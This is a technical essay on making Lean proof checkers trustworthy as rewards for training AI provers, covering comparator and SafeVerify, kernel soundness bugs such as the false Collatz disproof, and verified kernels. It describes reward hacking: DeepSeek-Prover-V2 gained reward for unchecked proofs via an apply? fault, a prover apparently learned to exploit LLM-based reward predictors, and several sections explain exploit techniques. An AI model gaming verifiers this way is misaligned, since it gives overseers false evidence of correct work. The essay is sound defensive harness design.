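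Users must also not compile the solution on the same machine before checking it, because its code could change the challenge file. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Boris Alexeev points out that this doesn't fit the way people work, since anyone developing a proof compiles it many times. Rute replied that people can compile the proof as often as they like if they keep the challenge file somewhere safe. Rute also thought the AI of the time couldn't carry out this attack, but a year later that is no longer a safe assumption.

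This condition matters for training because a harness could save time by first compiling every submission quickly and then running comparator only on those that compile. If both stages use the same machine and the first has no sandbox, the submission's code runs with full access before comparator starts. The first stage needs its own sandbox or a separate machine.

Comparator also accepts problems like those described earlier, in which the solver has to supply a definition, but according to its documentation, another verifier, possibly a person, must judge the answer. A fully automatic harness should probably avoid such problems or specify the answer in advance.

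### SafeVerify and verify_proof

*SafeVerify*, by GasStationManager, is older than comparator and performs many of the same checks. It replays a compiled target file and a compiled submission through the kernel, then checks that each declaration in the target has a counterpart in the submission with the same name, kind and statement, and that the submission uses only the three standard axioms. PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, has used it to verify some entries on its leaderboard.

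SafeVerify differs from comparator mainly in isolation. It starts from already compiled files and does not provide a sandbox for compiling them, though its documentation suggests using one. It also loads those files directly, so it lacks comparator's protection against malformed ones. It replays the submission but not the imports, which is faster and reasonable if the imports are the harness's own. A submission that brings extra files needs more care, because SafeVerify would accept those files without replaying them.

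SafeVerify's rule for unfinished definitions can also let a submission change more than the problem's author expects. A submission may rewrite any definition that depends on `sorry` in the target file. If a finished function g calls an unfinished function f, g depends on `sorry` too, so the submission may change both. The documentation suggests restructuring g to avoid this.

`verify_proof` from Axiom Math gives up more protection for speed. It takes a formal statement and a candidate proof, checks that the statements match, and by default rejects axioms beyond the standard three. But it relies on the Lean environment behaving correctly, and according to Axiom's documentation, "a sufficiently creative adversary" can use metaprogramming to make an invalid proof appear valid. Axiom doesn't expect to fix this, because slower tools already cover such cases, and it recommends also running those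 tools on untrusted code.

That design is sensible for people who check their own work. In a training run, however, the prover makes enough attempts to find a weakness by accident, and training then reinforces whatever earned the reward.

Some of the tool's optional settings weaken it further. To allow `native_decide` on a recent version of Lean, a developer can permit every axiom whose name fits a pattern. Axiom warns that a malicious submission could then declare a false axiom with a matching name.

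### Valid proofs that fail strict checks

Strict checks sometimes reject good proofs. In *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, Patel (2025) ran SafeVerify on solutions that three AI coding agents had written and that compiled without `sorry`. The solutions that passed were 203 of 234 from Claude Opus 4.5, 90 of 92 from GPT-5.1-Codex, and 39 of 45 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the 39 failures across the three agents came from `native_decide`, and a few of Sonnet's came from axioms it had been told not to add.

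These are mostly deliberate exclusions rather than checker errors. One solution used `native_decide` to show that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2, which is harmless and easy to prove another way. Another solved an entire Putnam problem by testing every case, which a human contestant could not do. A model could learn to avoid the tactic fairly quickly if proofs that used it never earned a reward.

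Other rejections are unrelated to the quality of the proof. The EPFL harness compares printed statements, so it may reject a theorem about `x` and `y` when the target uses `a` and `b`, although the kernel ignores such names. Comparator compares elaborated terms, but identical text can produce different terms in different files, as Wieser explains in Patel's discussion. Lean sometimes stores part of a term as an auxiliary declaration with a generated name that can depend on what came earlier in the file. An honest submission that adds a few lemmas before the main theorem might therefore fail the comparison.

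Allowing definitional equality, as Carneiro suggested, removes many of these rejections. Axiom's `verify_proof` does so by default. According to its documentation, the exact comparison is faster but may "very rarely" reject a valid proof. However, Thomas Zhu reports in the discussion about comparator that the team behind Seed-Prover, an AI prover, checked its final results using definitional equality and still had a few false rejections. One cause was adding the line `open Classical` before a theorem. This lets Lean use non-computable decision procedures, and if it inserts one into the statement, the kernel may be unable to turn the new statement into the old one by computation. The team inspected these cases by hand, which nobody can do for every attempt in a training run. Putting the same header in the target file and the submission should prevent this mismatch.

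The version of Lean also affects the result. Milikic and colleagues checked 23,092 proofs under Lean 4.9 and Lean 4.15. The verdict changed for 259 of them, and 247 of those passed under the older version but failed under the newer one. Developers therefore have good reason to keep one version throughout a project, but a harness on an old version misses later bug fixes. In work published in October 2026, the EPFL team used Lean 4.15, from January 2025, to match an existing dataset. Comparator has its own version requirements, and one user in the forum discussion spent much of a day finding versions of its components that worked together.

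Valid proofs probably lose the reward more often because of time limits than because of mismatched statements. In a sample of 24,576 attempts from the EPFL training run, 870 exceeded the 60-second limit. When Milikic and colleagues reran these with a 600-second limit, 797 finished, and 463 of those (58.1%) were valid. The shorter limit therefore withheld the reward from about 3% of all valid proofs, counting those that passed the first time. The loss is small but not random, since slow proofs are more likely to be long or to use heavy automation, which some theorems may need.

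### Time and memory in a training loop

The EPFL run scored 1,024 attempts in each training step. With 64 Lean workers, scoring took about 420 seconds, or 40% of the step, and the expensive graphics processors were idle during that time. Going from 32 to 64 workers raised the speed by 15%, but going from 64 to 96 added less than 1%, probably because a few slow proofs determined when each batch finished. Other projects have used far more hardware, with 640 processor cores for Kimina-Prover and thousands for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Memory is also a constraint, since every worker has to keep Mathlib available. The EPFL team collected its benchmark on machines with about a terabyte of memory.

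Comparator adds further computing time. Böving measured about 20 seconds on one core to check a proof of an Erdős problem, including the kernel's recheck of Mathlib, and guessed that training would need each check to take a second or less. Rute also thought 20 seconds was probably too slow for many training runs, but noted that only proofs that compile need the check.

A rough calculation suggests that running comparator would slow training considerably, but not prohibitively. About 64% of the EPFL attempts that received a verdict were valid, so comparator would have to check some 650 of the 1,024 attempts in each step. At 20 seconds per check, spread over 64 workers, this would add around 200 seconds, making the step about a fifth longer. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that 64 simultaneous checks would each run as fast as Böving's single one. The added time would be much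 smaller on harder problems, where few attempts compile.

Most of the rechecking is also unnecessary, because Mathlib doesn't change between attempts. Böving describes a shortcut that treats each theorem from a trusted library as an axiom and adds it to the list of permitted axioms. The kernel then skips the library's proofs, though it still processes the definitions. Böving was reluctant to put this shortcut into the official tool, because "passed comparator" would no longer have a single meaning. Niels Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name, so that a flaw in it would not damage trust in the full one.

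Several of the other checks are fast enough for training. On 10,000 proofs, the EPFL harness averaged 0.179 seconds per proof and Kimina Lean Server averaged 0.164. Only the EPFL figure includes a text filter and a comparison of the theorem's statement. The two systems differ in other ways, but these checks evidently don't need to add much time. Vamshi and Yang ran the axiom report on every successful proof in all their experiments, so that is practical too. Replaying only the submission's own declarations should also be fast enough, since they are a tiny fraction of what comparator rechecks.

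A reasonable harness would therefore run a fast first stage in a sandbox, then check the statement, the axioms and the replayed declarations of every proof that compiles. It could run comparator only on a random sample and on final results. If 1% of accepted proofs exploited a fault that comparator catches, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such proof about 95% of the time. By then the prover would have been rewarded for other such proofs, so the developers would have to go back to an earlier version of the model.

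Milikic and colleagues tried to save time differently, by replacing some of Lean's verdicts with predictions. Two language models examined each attempt while Lean was still checking it. By the time the models finished, after about 90 seconds, Lean had returned verdicts on about 43% of attempts. The harness kept those verdicts and used predictions for nearly all the rest, which cut the time per training step by 31%. After one pass through the training problems, the prover solved 62.2% of miniF2F at the first attempt, compared with 62.4% for a prover trained on Lean's verdicts alone. Cutting Lean's time limit to 13 seconds made training steps equally short, but the resulting prover solved only 59.8%.

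The predictions did little visible harm in a short run, and Lean checked all the final test results. But the predictor became less reliable as training went on, wrongly accepting 17.8% of invalid proofs at step 25 and 28.9% at step 250. Two simpler predictors accepted 74.1% and 99.6% of invalid proofs by step 250, which Milikic and colleagues consider consistent with the prover learning to exploit them. In a system like this, the final reward for more than half of the attempts doesn't come from the kernel.

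## Errors in the kernel itself

Comparator turns a submission into inert text before checking it, but a kernel still has to process that text, and the kernel can have bugs. In 2026 people found, often with the help of AI, several ways to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of `False`. Even if the statement is right and the axiom report is clean, the harness may reward an invalid proof because the kernel accepted it.

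### A wrong logic or a wrong program

A kernel can accept a false theorem because its logic is inconsistent, meaning that the rules lead to a contradiction. Early set theory was inconsistent because it allowed a set of all sets that don't contain themselves, which would contain itself exactly when it doesn't. Every kernel that correctly implements an inconsistent logic accepts a proof of the contradiction, so checking the proof with more kernels for the same logic doesn't help, and the only repair is to change the rules.

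A kernel can also accept a false theorem when its logic is sound but its code omits a check that the rules require. Another kernel that includes the check will reject the same proof. Every Lean fault described below is of this kind. The consistency result for Lean's theory mentioned earlier could not have prevented them, because it concerns the rules and not the code.

Lean's designers kept the kernel simple partly because they periodically heard of soundness bugs in Rocq, an older proof assistant whose developers maintain a public list of critical bugs. According to Carneiro, this seemed to work, since nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during Lean 3's release history.

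### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" that contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

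The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). An inductive type is a type whose definition lists the ways of building its elements, called constructors. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The type is nested if a constructor takes a container of the elements being defined, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of smaller trees. Here is a small, correct example:

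```
inductive Labelled (label : ℕ) (α : Type) where
  | mk (content : α)

inductive Chain where
  | stop
  | link (next : Labelled 5 Chain)
```

`Labelled` has two parameters, a number and a type, but its constructor stores only an element of the type, so the number is a phantom parameter. `Chain` is nested because each link contains a labelled chain.

To process `Chain`, the kernel replaces `Labelled 5 Chain` with an auxiliary type that has the same fields, with `Chain` filled in. The auxiliary type's constructor therefore stores a `Chain`, and the 5 no longer appears. The kernel checked the auxiliary type but not the missing argument, so it would have accepted an argument of the wrong type, and a carefully chosen one led to a proof of `False`.

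Lean's elaborator does check these arguments, so ordinary source text cannot trigger the bug. A submission has to use metaprogramming to send the declaration directly to the kernel.

Nanoda checked the argument too, but its older version had a different gap. A projection is a term that extracts one field from a structure, and it names the type of structure it expects. The older nanoda did not verify that name. In the Collatz proof, it inspected the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but wrongly accepted it.

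De Moura describes the two bugs as unrelated. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), a public security record, lists the missing projection check as a fault in Lean's own kernel too. If that is right, the two kernels shared a weakness, and the bugs were less of a coincidence than de Moura's account suggests.

Both bugs were fixed quickly. Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz file to a small proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and issued a new release the same day. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean bug could be exploited even against comparator.

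Kumar believes the timing was coincidental but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had become available. Either way, a harness that keeps using old versions of its checkers is vulnerable, since a prover can learn where to look from any published bug report.

Some people responded by proposing to restrict metaprogramming in Lean. De Moura calls this misguided because the elaborator is untrusted by design and an attacker could bypass it by writing compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad declarations on its own. This is a good argument about kernel design, but it applies less to a training harness, which can be set up to accept only source text. A prover that cannot run its own code during compilation has no obvious way to write a compiled file, so banning metaprogramming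 in submissions is a sensible extra precaution, as long as nobody relies on it alone.

### A malformed number

Half a year earlier, a Lean file had appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, with an axiom report that listed only `propext`. The file, described in Hanson (2026), *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, exploited a flaw in the kernel's fast arithmetic.

The kernel does arithmetic on the objects that represent natural numbers in memory. Hanson's file used a metaprogram to pass the kernel an object that was labelled as a natural number but didn't represent one. The kernel's comparison code assumes that its inputs are well formed. When it compared this object with an ordinary large number, it returned two contradictory results, and Fermat's theorem followed from the contradiction.

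lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the file, but comparator rejected it. SafeVerify loads compiled files, which preserve the malformed object. Comparator uses a text export, which turned the object into the ordinary number 4,294,967,296. One of the two answers is wrong for that number, so the proof no longer passed.

People disagreed about whether this was a kernel bug. GasStationManager thought that a kernel with its own fast arithmetic should make that arithmetic robust. Henrik Böving thought the numbers were a distraction. The kernel assumes that Lean built every object in the normal way, and it can't guard every memory access against code that breaks this assumption. Böving suspected that similar tricks would work on Rocq's kernel.

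Böving is probably right that patching the arithmetic would leave many similar attacks open. The classification doesn't matter for a reward, though, because a harness that loads a submission's compiled files would have rewarded the proof. Within six hours, GasStationManager had changed SafeVerify to check for unsafe definitions before replaying a file instead of afterwards, when the replay had already dropped them.

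### Bugs found by searching

People found bugs in Lean's kernel quickly once they began to search it with AI. Three days before the Collatz file appeared, Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the bug required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so the exploit didn't work against comparator.

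After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO search the kernel for errors with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. De Moura lists six resulting fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three of the errors fixed as soundness bugs, one as a possible soundness issue, and two as posing no known threat to soundness.

Only one of the six mistakes affected comparator. Lean sorts types into levels, and the lowest level, `Prop`, contains the propositions. Special rules apply there, so the kernel must detect when a type might belong to `Prop`. It missed some cases in which the level was a complicated expression. A proof that exploited this mistake would still have worked after export and passed comparator, unless the user had also turned on an external kernel. Nanoda caught all six mistakes.

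Openwall (2026), a site that publishes security reports, quotes de Moura's reaction to the Collatz case: "This is going to keep happening." De Moura published a second postmortem, about the bug hunt, on August 24. A person with a current model can evidently find such bugs, but this doesn't settle whether a prover would look for them without being asked.

### Paulson's objection

On July 30, Lawrence Paulson, the creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, used the Collatz case to criticize Lean's whole design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He contrasts Lean with set theory and simple type theory, which assume only a few basic principles. Their users have to derive recursive types and functions from these. The derivations are laborious, but a mistake in one cannot make the system inconsistent, because the kernel checks each derivation like any other proof. Lean and Rocq build such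 features into the kernel instead. Paulson notes that a number of Rocq's soundness bugs involved pattern matching in recursive functions.

Paulson also objects to storing proof terms. Robin Milner showed half a century ago that a system can do without them if "theorem" is a protected type and only the rules of inference can create objects of that type. The program can then discard the proof once it has established the theorem. Supporters of proof terms reply that an independent program can recheck a stored proof, but Paulson was "not aware of a single instance" in which such a checker had caught a soundness error that got past the kernel. He sees proof terms as a burdensome backup that failed when it was needed.

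Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few by Paulson's account. Paulson recommends that anyone mainly concerned with soundness use HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with very small kernels, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the bugs found with OpenAI's help. His report weakens Paulson's claim about independent checkers but doesn't quite refute it. In de Moura's account, people found these bugs by searching Lean's kernel, and nanoda did not expose a false proof that anyone was relying on. But nanoda would have rejected a proof that used the `Prop` bug to get past comparator. The lack of earlier catches is also weak evidence against independent checkers, because for years there were very few kernel bugs to catch.

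The January case shows an advantage of proof terms. Comparator stopped that attack because it could export the proof and check it separately from the submission's code. In Milner's design, the kernel normally shares a process with the code that calls it, so code that corrupts memory could presumably forge a theorem there too.

Paulson's complaint about the size of the kernel is better supported. The Collatz bug was in the kind of feature that Paulson wants to keep outside it. The theory behind nested types was probably not at fault. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, considers it plausible and blames the "hairy bookkeeping" of the implementation. Removing the need for that bookkeeping from the kernel would also remove the risk of bugs in it. In August Breitner announced a tool that can build any Lean inductive type from five basic ones and prove that the result follows the expected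 rules. This is close to what Paulson is asking for, and it suggests that Lean's logic doesn't need all of its built-in machinery. The developers have since begun to simplify the logic that every kernel has to implement.

### When two checkers miss the same proof

The usual argument for a second kernel is a multiplication. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand. Out of a million bad proofs, the first checker accepts 1,000. If the second accepts one in a thousand of these, a single bad proof gets past both. The general rule is:

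P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

The one-in-a-million result holds only if the last factor is still 1 in 1,000. That is true if the checkers' errors are independent, but programs that do the same job tend to share errors.

Suppose 100 of each checker's 1,000 wrong acceptances come from the same mistake, perhaps because one developer copied a piece of the other's code. Both checkers then accept those 100 bad proofs. Their remaining 900 errors each overlap by chance in about one case, so about 101 bad proofs in a million get past both checkers, or roughly 1 in 10,000. That is about a hundred times worse than the first estimate, even though nine tenths of each checker's errors are its own.

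Multiplying the error rates is even less useful against an attacker. The one-in-a-thousand rate applies to bad proofs chosen at random, which is not how an attacker chooses them. Suppose it takes about 1,000 attempts to find a trick that fools one checker and another 1,000 to find one that fools the other. If both tricks fit into one proof, the attacker needs about 2,000 attempts rather than the million that multiplying would suggest. The Collatz proof combined two bugs in this way.

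A prover can search for one exploit at a time much more easily if it sees each kernel's verdict separately. A harness that uses several kernels should therefore give a reward only when all of them accept the proof. An auxiliary reward for each kernel that accepts would show the prover when it had exploited a bug in one of them and give it a reason to continue.

### How independent the kernels are

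The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that tests whether Lean's proof checkers reject invalid proofs and accept valid ones. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept. In a February 2026 update in the Zulip Chat Archive, Breitner counted five checkers, three of them serious and complete: the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean. By December there were 36.

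There are probably far fewer than 36 independent checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as derived directly from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". It had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had ported the official kernel's treatment of inductive types, so adding it as a second checker would not have helped against that attack. Other checkers descend from nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental one that skips some of nanoda's comparisons to save time and rejected all 49 invalid proofs in its test run.

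A perfect score in the Arena is reassuring, but a checker that earns one could still miss a new attack, because the tests cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of. Lean's developers added the Collatz exploit to the tests after Gopinathan's report, so a checker that passes today would catch that attack.

### Kernels with a proof of consistency

Breitner wanted a checker whose approval "really really means the proof is ok". Carneiro was already working on a proof that lean4lean follows Lean's rules and that the rules are consistent, but the consistency part did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura thinks an attempt to finish that part would have exposed the Collatz bug.

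Breitner's first approach, at the end of July, was to ask Claude to modify nanoda to justify each of its steps in a small, separate system for set theory. Such a program needs no general proof of its own correctness, because each proof it accepts comes with a justification. The modified program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

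The eventual result was con-leche, a kernel written in Lean, with a proof about the kernel program itself. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), "proven consistent" means that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type corresponds to a set and each term of that type to a member of the set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False`.

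This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. It also addresses worries about Lean's logic, because if the rules that con-leche implements were contradictory, the accepted environment would have no model.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. One is that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because no consistent system strong enough for ordinary mathematics can prove its own consistency. Another is that the proof about con-leche is valid. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, even though doubts about the official kernel were the reason for building con-leche. A kernel bug could have let a faulty consistency proof through, and because an AI wrote the proof, the manual's advice about unreviewed AI-generated proofs would apply to any part that nobody has read. But a bug would matter only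 if the proof triggered it, and other kernels can recheck the proof.

Consistency also isn't enough for a reward, because a consistent kernel may still reject valid proofs, and no kernel can detect a misformalization.

Con-leche is at least as fast as the official kernel. It checks an export of all of Mathlib with 31% fewer instructions, finishing in about 100 seconds on eight threads. That is still far too slow to repeat for every attempt in training. The Lean FRO is working on incremental checking, which would let an external kernel avoid starting from scratch each time.

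Since October 2026, Lean has included four external kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check --paranoid` exports a project and runs all four, along with the official kernel, in a sandbox. De Moura expected Carneiro's proof about lean4lean to be complete within a few months. Breitner has since heard rumours that AI has finished the theoretical part, though nobody has published it.

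### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Con-leche got a large public test within weeks. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the results of many of the checks on the first day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes an exported proof of about 62 gigabytes. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, and Nanoda accepted the same export in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads. The official kernel, which can use only one thread for an export, was still checking the export when Sutherland last updated the page, but it had already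 replayed all 175,187 modules from the compiled files.

Some of the checks didn't produce a verdict at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 declined to check the proof because they didn't support one of its inductive types, though a newer con-leche did. Lean4lean reached its default step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. None of these results was a rejection, but a harness that counts anything other than "accept" as a failure would have scored this correct proof 0. Training harnesses should record such cases separately, or they will penalize provers for using features that a checker doesn't yet support.

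The community was confident in the proof because several checks supported it. People used two separate tools to compare the theorem with Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and they ran kernels written in different programming languages on an export that no code in the submission could influence. Con-leche and con-ron added protection against a flaw in Lean's logic, which all the other kernels would have shared. This is about the strongest evidence currently available for a formal proof, and very few training rewards are backed by anything like it.

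### Faults beneath a verified kernel

A proof about con-leche applies to the program as defined in its source code, but the computer runs a compiled version. That version relies on Lean's runtime, the low-level code that manages memory and handles large numbers. A fault in the compiler or the runtime can make the running program behave differently from the one in the proof.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. A Claude agent ran the library on more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

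To store an array, the runtime needed 24 bytes more than the array's size. For a request of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then set aside only about 23 bytes, and the program could write far past them, overwriting adjacent memory. The proofs about lean-zip were valid, but they assumed a working runtime. The test didn't produce a false theorem, and a memory fault in a checker would more often crash it than make it accept a false proof. But an attacker who can control what gets overwritten may be able to change the checker's verdict.

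The string fault that Trail of Bits found is another example. A proof checked by the official kernel, which is written in C++, could exploit it only through `native_decide`. Con-leche is compiled Lean code, so a similar disagreement between a function's definition and its compiled version could affect con-leche directly if con-leche used that function.

Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, guards against faults in con-leche's compiler and runtime. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that it follows con-leche's algorithm. Con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that they have the same fault as con-leche's, so a proof that passes both kernels is well protected against these errors. The `--paranoid` option also runs a version of the official kernel with a stricter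 memory allocator, which stops the program when it detects corrupted memory.

Con-ron is not an independent check on con-leche's reasoning, because it uses the same algorithm and depends on the same consistency proof. If that proof had a gap, both kernels could accept the same false theorem. Nanoda is slower and has no such proof, but its developer wrote it separately, so it is worth running alongside them.

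## What provers have been observed to exploit

The best-documented case of a prover exploiting such a gap is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released in April 2025. Its harness counted at least three proofs as correct although the kernel had never checked them. There is no sign that anyone had asked the model to look for a fault.

In each round of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems and received the usual reward of 1 or 0 for each proof. DeepSeek trained versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters and tested both on Lean 4.9.0. Huajian Xin, a co-author, later said on the Lean forum that the previous prover's harness had relied on Lean's warning messages, and that the new one probably did too.

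### How the `apply?` fault worked

`apply?` is a search tactic for people writing a proof by hand. It looks through the library for theorems that might help and prints them as suggestions. If none of them finishes the proof, it fills the gap with `sorry` so the author can keep working without an error message.

In the forum discussion that Jiang started, Thomas Zhu and others worked out how Lean's usual `sorry` warning could disappear in Lean 4.9.0. Two things had to happen in the same proof:

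1. `apply?` left a synthetic placeholder, the kind that Lean inserts after a tactic fails. Lean expects an error message to accompany such a placeholder, so it holds back later messages about the same proof. But `apply?` had not printed an error.
2. Another step brought in a type whose universe level, its rank among Lean's types, Lean could not work out. This was a real error, and Lean gave up on the theorem, but because of the placeholder it did not print the error.

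The theorem therefore never entered the environment, and the kernel never checked it. The harness detected only that the file compiled with no errors and no `sorry` warning. `apply?` alone was not enough to cause this, since a one-line test proof that used only `apply?` still produced the warning.

### Three proofs and a supposed skill

One of the three proofs is for a 2005 problem from the Putnam competition. It concerns an n × n table of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal. If some a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, the task is to show that ab ≤ n. In outline, the model's argument was:

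ab = toNat(ab) ≤ toNat(n) = n

`Cardinal.toNat` converts a cardinal number, which measures the size of a set, into a natural number. The first and last steps only turn ordinary numbers into cardinals and back. The middle step contains the entire problem to be proved, and the model's proof of it was `apply?`. The argument never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal. Converting to cardinals, however, introduced the unresolved universe level that made Lean's messages disappear.

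The second proof, for a 2007 Putnam problem about counting pairs of polynomials, restates the claim several times and then reaches `apply?` after a similar detour. The third, for a problem in the validation half of miniF2F, needs the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means but has `apply?` in place of a proof of it.

The effect on the miniF2F score was small. A forum user ran the axiom report on the 439 miniF2F solutions DeepSeek had released, and 438 passed. The validation score fell by 0.4 percentage points, but the headline score of 88.9%, which comes from the test half, did not change.

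The effect on PutnamBench was more serious. The large model had solved 49 of 658 problems, and the small one had solved 13 that the large one could not. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues noted that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and a related lemma, while the large model did not. They suggested the technique helped with problems that need "nuanced manipulation of cardinal values". Their two printed examples are the two faulty Putnam proofs. Zhu strongly suspected that the small model made the same error every time it used `Cardinal.toNat`, but the discussion did not settle how many of the other 11 solutions were valid.

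The scores were themselves a warning sign. When the models wrote proofs without reasoning first, the small one solved 23 Putnam problems in 1,024 attempts each and the large one solved 16. The small model solved only 11 when it reasoned first. On miniF2F, the large model was ahead in both modes. It is odd that the small model beat one almost a hundred times its size on a single benchmark, and odder that it did so in its usually weaker mode.

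A forum user pointed out the faulty proofs the day after the release. Xin replied that the team was on holiday and probably wouldn't have an update before May 6. Xin had not seen `apply?` in any proof from the previous prover and called these proofs "new features in v2". Vamshi and Yang credit DeepSeek's report with documenting the fault, so the company presumably revised its account later.

Sources differ on when Lean fixed the problem. A forum user who tested several versions reports that the silent failure occurs only up to Lean 4.12.0, which would mean that versions without it were already available when DeepSeek published. Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the fix to Lean 4.20.0. Both can be right if Lean first began to report the error and later changed how `apply?` behaves. Either way, DeepSeek would probably have avoided these three false acceptances with a newer version of Lean.

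### Which checks catch these proofs

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explained to DeepSeek which of the usual checks would have caught the fault. Compiling the file would not have caught it. Neither would lean4checker alone, because it replays the theorems in a compiled file and this theorem wasn't there. The command `#print axioms` would have caught it, but only with an error saying that no theorem of that name exists. A harness that only searches the axiom report for `sorryAx` would therefore still have accepted the proof.

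Newer versions of Lean give a different result. Kim Morrison ran a variant of the fault through Rob Lewis's autograder for students' Lean homework. The autograder reported "Declaration not found in submission" on Lean 4.9.0 and "Proof contains sorry" on Lean 4.15.0. This explains why the forum users describe a missing theorem, while Vamshi and Yang, who used Lean 4.15.0, describe a theorem that depends on `sorryAx`.

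While investigating, Zhu found a separate bug in Lean 4.19.0. In a case with a similar universe problem, the axiom report listed no axioms for a false theorem that the kernel had not accepted. Lean did print an error when it compiled the theorem, so a harness should require both an error-free compilation and a clean axiom report.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that comparator does not address the `apply?` bug, because the bug "operated below the tactic layer". This seems mistaken. Comparator looks for each target theorem in the exported solution, so a theorem that never entered the environment would fail the comparison, and one that entered with `sorryAx` among its axioms would fail the axiom check. This conclusion is based on comparator's documented design, not on a test, since comparator is newer than DeepSeek's proofs.

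### The audit by Vamshi and Yang

In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang published a much larger set of examples that they found while testing a proof-search method. They used three existing provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, and did not train any of them.

In their method, the same model plays three roles. It proposes the next step of a proof in English, writes complete Lean proofs that follow the plan so far, and acts as a critic that rates each proposed step. The method is a Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a tree of partial plans and returns most often to the branches that have scored well, while still trying neglected ones. The score for a new step is:

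reward = (average critic rating) / 100 + (accepted proofs) / (proofs attempted)

The critic rates each step five times on a scale from 0 to 100, and both parts of the reward lie between 0 and 1. A proof is accepted if it compiles without a reported `sorry`. The reward only determines where the search goes next and never changes the model's weights. Vamshi and Yang compared this search with plain sampling, in which the model writes the same number of independent proofs.

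They then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that had compiled, from all three models on all four benchmarks, and rejected any that depended on `sorryAx`. If a rejected proof contained `apply?` or one of the cardinal lemmas, they also removed that part and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled. All the rejected proofs came from DeepSeek's model on PutnamBench, where each method had attempted 659 problems:

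| Attempts per problem | Method | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Plain sampling | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| 32 | Tree search | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| 128 | Plain sampling | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 128 | Tree search | 44 | 25 | 19 |

Before the audit, DeepSeek's model with tree search was ahead of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B with tree search, by 27 problems to 26 at the smaller budget and 44 to 36 at the larger one. Afterwards it was well behind, with 16 and 25. Under plain sampling, going from 32 to 128 attempts added five accepted solutions, but only one was valid.

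Tree search found more solutions than plain sampling, both ones that passed the audit and ones that failed it. Vamshi and Yang explicitly do not attribute these counts to the search for a high reward, and the proportions support their caution about whether it led the model to cheat more. With 128 attempts, the audit removed 44% of the solutions from plain sampling and 43% of those from tree search. With 32 attempts, it removed 31% and 41%, but that difference comes from a handful of problems in a single run.

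They do think a search like theirs could lead a model that already produces such proofs to produce more of them. This is plausible, because the reward counted an invalid proof as a success and so favoured the branches that led to it. Putting the axiom check inside the reward and comparing the results could test this.

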